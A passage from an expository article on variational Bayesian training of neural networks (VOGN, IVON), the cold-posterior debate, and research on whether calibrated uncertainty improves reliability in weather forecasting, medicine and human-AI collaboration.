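The evidence for improved uncertainty on out-of-distribution data, which the abstract lists among the benefits, is thinner. The team trained networks on CIFAR-10, then tested them on pictures of house numbers and of indoor and outdoor scenes, which belong to none of the ten classes. For ResNet-18 and AlexNet, a mid-sized image network, histograms showed that VOGN's predictions had high uncertainty on the unfamiliar images and mostly low uncertainty on familiar ones, as they should. Networks trained with Adam often made confident predictions on the unfamiliar images. The researchers also scored how well each method told the two kinds of image apart, but they conceded that these scores "do not provide a clear story across architectures", so the claim rests mainly on the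 histograms.

### Learning one task after another

A posterior can also carry knowledge from one task to the next. Cuong Nguyen, Yingzhen Li, Thang Bui and Turner applied this idea in Variational Continual Learning, a 2017 method for training a network on a sequence of tasks when data from earlier tasks is no longer available. Ordinary training on a second task tends to overwrite the weights needed for the first. Variational Continual Learning uses the approximate posterior from the first task as the prior for the second, so the KL term penalises changes to weights that the first task determined precisely. Moving a weight's mean by 0.05 adds 12.5 to the KL term if the weight's standard deviation after the first task is 0.01, but only about 0.001 if it is 1.

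The original method fitted each posterior with Bayes by Backprop, which Osawa and colleagues replaced with VOGN. They tested the change on Permuted MNIST, a series of ten tasks that use the same handwritten digits but shuffle the pixels in a different fixed order for each task. Over 20 runs, VOGN's average accuracy was at least as good as Variational Continual Learning's and far better than that of Elastic Weight Consolidation, a well-known alternative. The clear gain was in speed, as VOGN needed 100 epochs per task instead of 800. The network was small, with only two hidden layers of 100 units.

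### The cold-posterior dispute

A few months later, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, questioned whether the posterior was worth approximating. They raised it to a power, using $p(\theta\mid D)^{1/T}$, where the temperature $T=1$ gives the ordinary posterior. At $T=1/5$ the distribution is narrower, as if every data point had occurred five times. They drew samples from these distributions by simulation, without assuming a Gaussian shape. For an image network on CIFAR-10 and a text network on film reviews, predictions at $T=1$ were worse than those of a single network trained with SGD, and lowering $T$ made them much better. On CIFAR-10 the improvement persisted down to $T=0.0001$.

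If the model and prior are right, $T=1$ should predict best. A better result at a lower temperature means something is wrong with the prior, the likelihood or the sampling, and a closer approximation to the posterior could then make predictions worse. Wenzel and colleagues found signs that earlier researchers had met the problem without naming it. One example is the VOGN paper, where they traced KL weights of 1/5 and 1/10 to the factor $\rho$. They knew of no published Bayesian deep learning that performed well at $T=1$.

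VOGN is a partial counterexample. In runs without data augmentation, $\rho$ was 1 and $\tau$ had risen to 1 by the end of training, so the KL term finished with its full weight, although damping still narrowed $q$. On AlexNet, such a run had the best log-likelihood and calibration of the three methods compared, but MC-dropout was three percentage points more accurate.

The strongest reply was *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), which used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the most trusted sampling method, with as much computation as over 60 million epochs of ordinary training on CIFAR-10. At $T=1$ the samples beat both SGD and an ensemble of 50 separately trained networks on accuracy and log-likelihood. When the researchers reran the code of Wenzel and colleagues without data augmentation, the cold-posterior effect disappeared. On the film reviews, which involved no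 augmentation, the two groups used the same type of network but disagreed about whether $T=1$ was best.

Data augmentation is a plausible cause of the cold posterior effect because randomly altered copies of an image are not independent data, so the usual likelihood no longer describes them. *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) argues that tempering the likelihood is enough to correct for this, which lends some support to VOGN's rescaled $N$. But in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect* (2021), Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues built models that treat augmentation properly, and the effect persisted. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reports that augmentation, a poor prior and dataset curation could each produce the effect alone.

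Turner and Wenzel both contributed to *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (Fortuin, Ober and colleagues, 2021), which examined the weights that SGD finds and built priors to resemble them. In fully connected networks, priors that allow more very large weights removed the cold posterior effect. In ResNets, priors that correlate neighbouring weights improved performance but made the effect slightly stronger. A bad prior therefore explains the effect in some cases but not others. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) proposes more generally that the effect appears only when the Bayesian model underfits.

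A newer explanation concerns the factorised Gaussian itself. In *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), including Swaroop, proved that in linear regression with a standard prior this approximation is on average too uncertain about inputs like the training data. The earlier example of two weights with a correlation of −0.9 shows why. Such a posterior arises when the two inputs usually rise and fall together, so the data determine the sum of the weights well and their difference badly. Variational inference gives the sum 1.9 times its true variance and the difference 0.1 times. These ratios average 1, and Odgers and colleagues proved that this always holds across the principal directions of the posterior. If $q$ is over-confident in many directions, it must therefore be badly under-confident in a few, and the data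 lie along those few.

The problem grows with the number of weights. When the training inputs varied along a single line in 1,024 dimensions, the approximation was almost as uncertain about familiar inputs as the prior was. Lowering the temperature corrected this. On real regression data, temperatures below 1 gave predictions closest to the exact ones for familiar inputs. The best temperatures for unfamiliar inputs were higher, often above 1.

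This can't explain what Wenzel and colleagues saw, because they did not use a factorised Gaussian, but it applies directly to VOGN. The narrowing that improves calibration on test images may make the network over-confident on images unlike its training data, and no single temperature works well for both.

### IVON and larger models

Khan's group later removed VOGN's main expense. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, introduced IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton), which estimates curvature without individual gradients. It multiplies the batch gradient $\hat g$, taken at sampled weights $\theta$, by the distance of the sample from the mean $m$:

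$$\hat h=\hat g\,\frac{\theta-m}{\sigma^2}.$$

If the loss has curvature 5 and its minimum at $m$, the gradient at $\theta$ is $5(\theta-m)$ and the estimate is $5(\theta-m)^2/\sigma^2$. This averages 5 because $\sigma^2$ is the average of $(\theta-m)^2$. Individual estimates are noisy and can be negative, so IVON averages them over many steps and adds a correction that keeps the running average positive. IVON also drops VOGN's damping constant, and each step takes about as long as a step of Adam.

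On ImageNet with ResNet-50, a network of 26 million weights, IVON reached 77.5% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.022. SGD reached 76.6% and 0.038, and AdamW, a common variant of Adam, reached 75.2% and 0.066. IVON's result came from averaging predictions over 64 samples from the posterior. A single network with the mean weights scored 77.3% with a calibration error of 0.035, so averaging accounted for little of the accuracy gain and mattered more for calibration. Shen and colleagues normally set the factor that weights the data against the prior to $N$, the untempered value.

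They also compared IVON with VOGN on CIFAR-10, using the small ResNet-20. IVON reached 92.7% accuracy and VOGN 92.4%, both with a calibration error of 0.008. VOGN's accuracy was eight points higher than in 2019. Adam's accuracy had also been low that year, so the earlier figures probably reflect the training set-up more than the optimiser. An ensemble of five SGD networks was more accurate than either, at 93.6%, but had a higher calibration error of 0.014.

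IVON also brought variational training to language models. Shen and colleagues trained three GPT-2 models from scratch on about 49 billion tokens of web text. The largest, with 773 million weights, reached a perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) of 12.6, compared with 13.0 using AdamW. The scale of training from scratch has not grown much since. *SVRG and Beyond via Posterior Correction* (2025) returned to the 125-million-weight version and lowered its perplexity by adding a correction to IVON, but tripling the batch size gave similar results for the same amount of computation.

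Most of the newer work adapts existing models. *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (2025) replaced AdamW with IVON to fine-tune Llama-3.2-3B, which has about three billion weights. *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* (2026) applied IVON to models that answer questions about recordings.

By August 2026 IVON had been used to train models with seven billion weights. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych, 2026) applied it to reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, a use that has little to do with calibration. In the standard method, GRPO, a model makes several attempts at each problem and learns from the differences in their rewards, so it learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails. The paper's best variant draws four sets of weights from $q$ and makes four attempts with each, so that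 the attempts differ more. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 43.0% to 44.0% for Olmo-3 and from 45.4% to 46.9% for Qwen2.5-Math. Training took about 1.5 times as long.

These gains depend on a very narrow $q$. The value used in place of $N$ was one billion for Olmo-3, although there were only about 17,000 training problems. Lowering it to 100 million widened the noise, and training collapsed, with accuracy falling to zero. At ten billion, accuracy was 41.4%, below that of the standard method. Venkatkrishna and colleagues also examined the curvature estimates that IVON had learned during earlier fine-tuning on about two million examples. More than 92% were still within a tenth of their common starting value, so $q$ contained little information about which weights were more uncertain than others. The estimates kept changing during reinforcement learning, and these changes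 mattered, because the method did worse than GRPO with fixed, uniform noise of the same size.

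## Does calibrated uncertainty make AI more reliable?

The argument for calibration is that it reduces the harm from a model's mistakes, even if the model makes just as many. When a model's predicted probabilities match how often it is right, a person or program can identify doubtful predictions and ask an expert, gather more data or refuse to act.

### When a check is worth its price

Suppose a mistake costs $100, and a human check costs $5 and always catches the mistake. An unchecked prediction with a 2% chance of error costs $2 on average, and one with a 20% chance costs $20. Checking saves money on average when the chance of error exceeds 5%.

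Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions. The true chance of error is 2% for 900 of them and 20% for the other 100, so about 38 will be wrong. The table gives the average total cost if a user follows the 5% rule and takes the model's figures at face value.

| Chance of error the model gives | Predictions checked | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2% and 20% (correct) | 100 | 2,300 |
| 0.4% and 4% (over-confident) | 0 | 3,800 |
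| 6% and 60% (under-confident) | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 3.8% for every prediction | 0 | 3,800 |

With correct figures, the user saves 1,500 compared with checking nothing. If the model is over-confident by a factor of five, the saving disappears because even the risky predictions fall below the threshold. Under-confidence costs even more in this example, since the user pays for 900 checks that rarely find anything. The model in the last row is perfectly calibrated, but like the forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning, it gives the user no way to pick out the risky cases. The argument therefore holds only if the model separates risky predictions from safe ones as well as being right on average.

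The over-confident model does separate them. A user who knew that its figures were five times too low could check everything above 1% and recover the whole saving. But to learn that, the user would need a record of the model's errors under the conditions in which people will use it.

Höltgen (2026) proved when a rule of this kind works in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*. If the probabilities are calibrated within each group of cases that carry the same stakes, the total payoff a user expects equals the total they receive. Calibration over all cases together is not enough, because a model can be over-confident when mistakes are serious and under-confident when they are minor, and the two errors cancel in the average.

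### Who makes the argument

Osawa and colleagues motivated their 2019 paper with a version of this argument. They listed the lack of reliable confidence estimates among the problems that make deep learning hard to apply "where human lives are at risk" and proposed Bayesian methods as a remedy.

Turner's funders and partners have made broader claims. He belongs to the team behind the Probabilistic AI Hub, whose outline proposal appears in *Mathematical and Computational Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, published by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that includes the EPSRC. The team named "overly confident predictions" as a shortcoming of current AI and blamed shortcuts that researchers take to cope with large datasets and complex models. They promised reliable methods for drug discovery, autonomous vehicles and energy grids. In Lancaster University's announcement,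 the hub's director, Paul Fearnhead, spoke of reliable methods for "safety-critical applications". Cambridge's engineering department and Microsoft Research made similar promises in an earlier UKRI grant, *Machine Learning for Tomorrow*. In the abstract, they described current systems as brittle, and their plans included "uncertainty aware, robust methods for medical decision making".

These plans were written to win or announce funding, so they are evidence only of what the researchers hoped for. They are not Turner's personal statements either. He lists "uncertainty-aware approaches" among his research interests on his University of Cambridge page, which does not discuss AI risk.

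### Gaps between clusters of data

Suppose a hospital trains a model on patients in their twenties and their eighties, and then a 50-year-old arrives. The model should be less sure about this patient, and the 5% rule depends on it. In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019), Foong, Burt, Turner and a fourth co-author proved that two common approximations, the factorised Gaussian and MC-dropout, have trouble representing this extra uncertainty between groups of data when the network has a single hidden layer.

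The reason is easiest to see for dropout. Each hidden unit $i$ receives an input $a_i(x)$, which is a linear function of the data $x$, and outputs that value if it is positive and zero otherwise. If dropout keeps each unit with probability $\pi$, and $v_i$ is the weight from unit $i$ to the network's output, the variance of the output is

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)]=\pi(1-\pi)\sum_i v_i^2\,\max\big(0,a_i(x)\big)^2.$$

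Each term is flat at zero and then curves upwards, so the sum is a convex function of $x$. The variance halfway between two points therefore cannot exceed the average of the variances at those points, so uncertainty cannot be higher in the gap than on both sides of it.

The factorised Gaussian allows slightly more. Researchers usually centre their inputs, which puts the origin in the middle of the data. Along a straight line through the origin, moving outwards from a point near the middle makes the input to every hidden unit more variable. In one of the two directions, it also raises that input's mean or leaves it unchanged. Both changes increase the variance the unit adds to the output. Each unit therefore adds at least as much variance at one end of the line as in the middle, so the variance in the middle cannot exceed the sum of the variances at the two ends.

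If two clusters lie equally far from the origin on opposite sides, and the standard deviation of the output is 0.1 at each, it can be at most 0.14 anywhere on the line between them, however wide the gap. This limit applies to every factorised Gaussian, so changing alpha can't remove it. A different alpha could increase the uncertainty in the gap only by increasing it at the clusters too. Foong and colleagues found strong experimental evidence that exact inference does not have this defect, which points to the approximation as the cause rather than the network.

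The main reply is that depth can solve the problem. Farquhar, Smith and Gal argued in *Liberty or Depth* (2020) that a deep network can make up for a simple distribution over its weights, because many layers of independent weights can together produce complicated distributions over outputs. Foong and colleagues agree that this is possible, and proved that both families contain approximations with flexible uncertainty estimates for deep networks. But when they ran variational inference on deeper networks, they found that similar defects could persist. In that case, training would give the hospital poor uncertainty estimates even though a better $q$ exists.

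### Data unlike the training set

In *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023) compared Bayesian methods with ensembles of separately trained networks on a wider range of unfamiliar inputs than gaps alone. They used WILDS, a collection of datasets in which the test data differ from the training data as they might in practice. The test sets included animal photographs from new camera locations, satellite images from later years and product reviews by new customers. The researchers calculated a signed calibration error by subtracting confidence from accuracy, so a negative value means over-confidence.

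On the image classification tasks, every ensemble was more accurate and better calibrated than any single approximation. An early version of IVON was better calibrated than Bayes by Backprop on the animal photographs, but barely better than ordinary training on the satellite images.

The ranking changed on text. Ensembles of fine-tuned language models brought almost no benefit, probably because the members all started from the same pre-trained weights and reached similar solutions. A factorised Gaussian over the last layer was among the most accurate methods on both text tasks, but it was no better calibrated than ordinary training and was more over-confident on the product reviews.

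Seligmann and colleagues also noticed that ensembles mostly lower confidence. This helps when a model is over-confident, as most were, but ensembles of models that were already well calibrated tended to be under-confident. The method that best approximates the posterior is also not always the best calibrated. On artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images, several single approximations matched the predictions of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo better than a standard ensemble did, but the ensemble was better calibrated on the WILDS image tasks. A hospital choosing a method would learn more from testing it on another hospital's patients than from knowing how well it approximates the posterior.

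### Record-breaking weather

Weather forecasting provides newer and much larger tests, because every forecast can soon be checked against the actual weather. The two AI weather systems that Turner helped build can't be used in these tests, because each produces a single forecast without probabilities. In *End-to-end data-driven weather prediction*, Allen, Markou and colleagues (2025) scored Aardvark using root mean square error on a global grid and mean absolute error at weather stations, neither of which accounts for confidence. They wrote that ensembles of forecasts were still needed before operational use. In a preprint with the same title, Vaughan, Markou and colleagues (2024) noted that Aardvark belongs to a family of models that can make probabilistic predictions, but they trained it on root mean square error.

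Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues (2024), in *A Foundation Model for the Earth System*, also scored single forecasts from Aurora. They called ensembles crucial when predictions are uncertain and thought Aurora would be easy to extend to produce them. Walt, Kofinas and colleagues (2026) have since done this in *Xaurora*. They fine-tuned the small version of Aurora to produce many different forecasts from one starting state by adding random noise at each step. This increased the number of parameters by only 0.64%, and the accuracy came close to that of the best ensemble systems. They also cite two other probabilistic extensions of Aurora from 2026.

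The lack of probabilities matters most for extremes. Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 38°C or 42°C, and the record is 41°C. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 40°C, which does not show the 50% chance of a new record.

This effect underlies a 2026 dispute. Zhang and colleagues compared three single-forecast AI models with the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The AI models underestimated how often records fell and by how much, and their errors grew with the margin by which the record was broken. Zhang and colleagues concluded that AI models struggle to extrapolate beyond their training data. Dumé (2026) repeated this conclusion in June in the *Physics World* article *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events*. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026)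 replied in *Beyond the record* that even a perfect forecast of the average would fail this test. Such a forecast is bound to be too mild if researchers select only the days that turned out to be extreme.

In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) ran a fairer comparison, between AI ensembles and ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. They counted a temperature in 2022 as a record if it exceeded the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and time of day. Their main measure was the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). The first two columns below are for forecasts three days ahead, and the last covers a range of lead times.

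| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for records | Records observed per 100 forecast | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | baseline | 148 | 39–45% |
| Physics-based, statistically corrected | 14% | 72 | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen (also called GenCast) | 21% | about 95 | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | about 97 | 9–17% |

Both AI ensembles were nearly calibrated even for record-breaking events, while the raw physics-based ensemble underestimated the probability of these events. The corrected version of the physics-based ensemble missed few records but forecast too many, so a low miss rate does not show that an ensemble is calibrated.

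This test has a weakness because WeatherNext 2 trained on data up to 2021, and that data may include some temperatures above the 1979–2017 maximum. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided this problem by defining records over 1979–2021. Their four AI ensembles still beat the physics-based one on heat and cold at almost every lead time and margin. On wind, the advantage shrank for larger records and longer lead times.

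Wessel and colleagues found that the physics-based ensemble forecast too few heat records, whereas Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it forecast too many of the most extreme ones. The two studies used different datasets as the truth for their main results, which may partly explain the disagreement. When Van Velthoven and colleagues changed only that dataset in a separate test of single forecasts, the ranking of models could reverse. Both studies cover just one year.

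Still, this is good evidence that AI can give useful probabilities for events beyond the historical record, though it is less informative about Bayesian neural networks. WeatherGen generates its forecasts from random noise, and WeatherNext 2 was trained on a score that rewards an appropriate spread of forecasts. Neither fits a factorised Gaussian over its weights, but WeatherNext 2 combines several trained networks, which some researchers consider a rough approximation to a posterior.

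### Language models and the people who use them

A language model can ask for clarification or decline to answer when it is uncertain, but this only helps if it is most uncertain where it is most likely to be wrong. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley studied this in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), using a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI model picks it out and places it. In one test, the probabilities the model gave to its own actions averaged 97%, but only 53% of its placements were right. Asking it separately how likely each piece was to be the intended one cut the calibration error from 0.44 to 0.15.

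These separate estimates were still poor at identifying mistakes. Across GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, the probability that a wrong placement had higher uncertainty than a right one was between 55% and 66%, where random guessing would give 50%. When instructions were vague, errors increased and uncertainty rose with them, as it should. But when the available pieces included more lookalikes, the error rate rose from 19% to 50% while the uncertainty barely changed. The models asked for clarification on at most 17% of turns.

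The researchers then showed recorded turns to 210 people and asked how they would respond. When people saw only the model's usual message, they accepted 78% of the wrong placements. When the message described the chosen piece precisely and the researchers added a note of doubt to the wrong placements, people accepted only 36% of those, while still accepting 74% of the correct ones. This supports the reliability argument, since expressing doubt about the wrong placements changed what people said they would do. However, the researchers knew which placements were wrong. When the notes of doubt were based on the model's own uncertainty instead, people deferred to them but did not make better decisions.

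### Averages and aims

Even good calibration is a property of a group of predictions. Höltgen writes that it gives the number of events that will occur "without telling you which ones". Suppose a model gives 95% confidence on each of 10,000 cases, and is right on 99% of the 9,000 common cases and 59% of the 1,000 rare ones, or 9,500 in all. Its calibration error is zero, but its chance of error on a rare case is 41%, not the stated 5%. If rare cases later make up half the total, accuracy falls to 79% while the stated confidence stays at 95%, a problem the original calibration test would not have revealed.

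Calibration also concerns what a system knows, not its goals. In the checking example, the model supplied the chances of error, but the costs of 100 for a mistake and 5 for a check were set outside the model. If the operator puts the cost of a mistake at 10, perhaps because someone else bears the rest, the threshold rises from 5% to 50%. The same calibrated model then sends nothing for checking, not even the predictions with a 20% chance of error. Well-calibrated estimates of who will fall for a scam would make a fraudster more dangerous.
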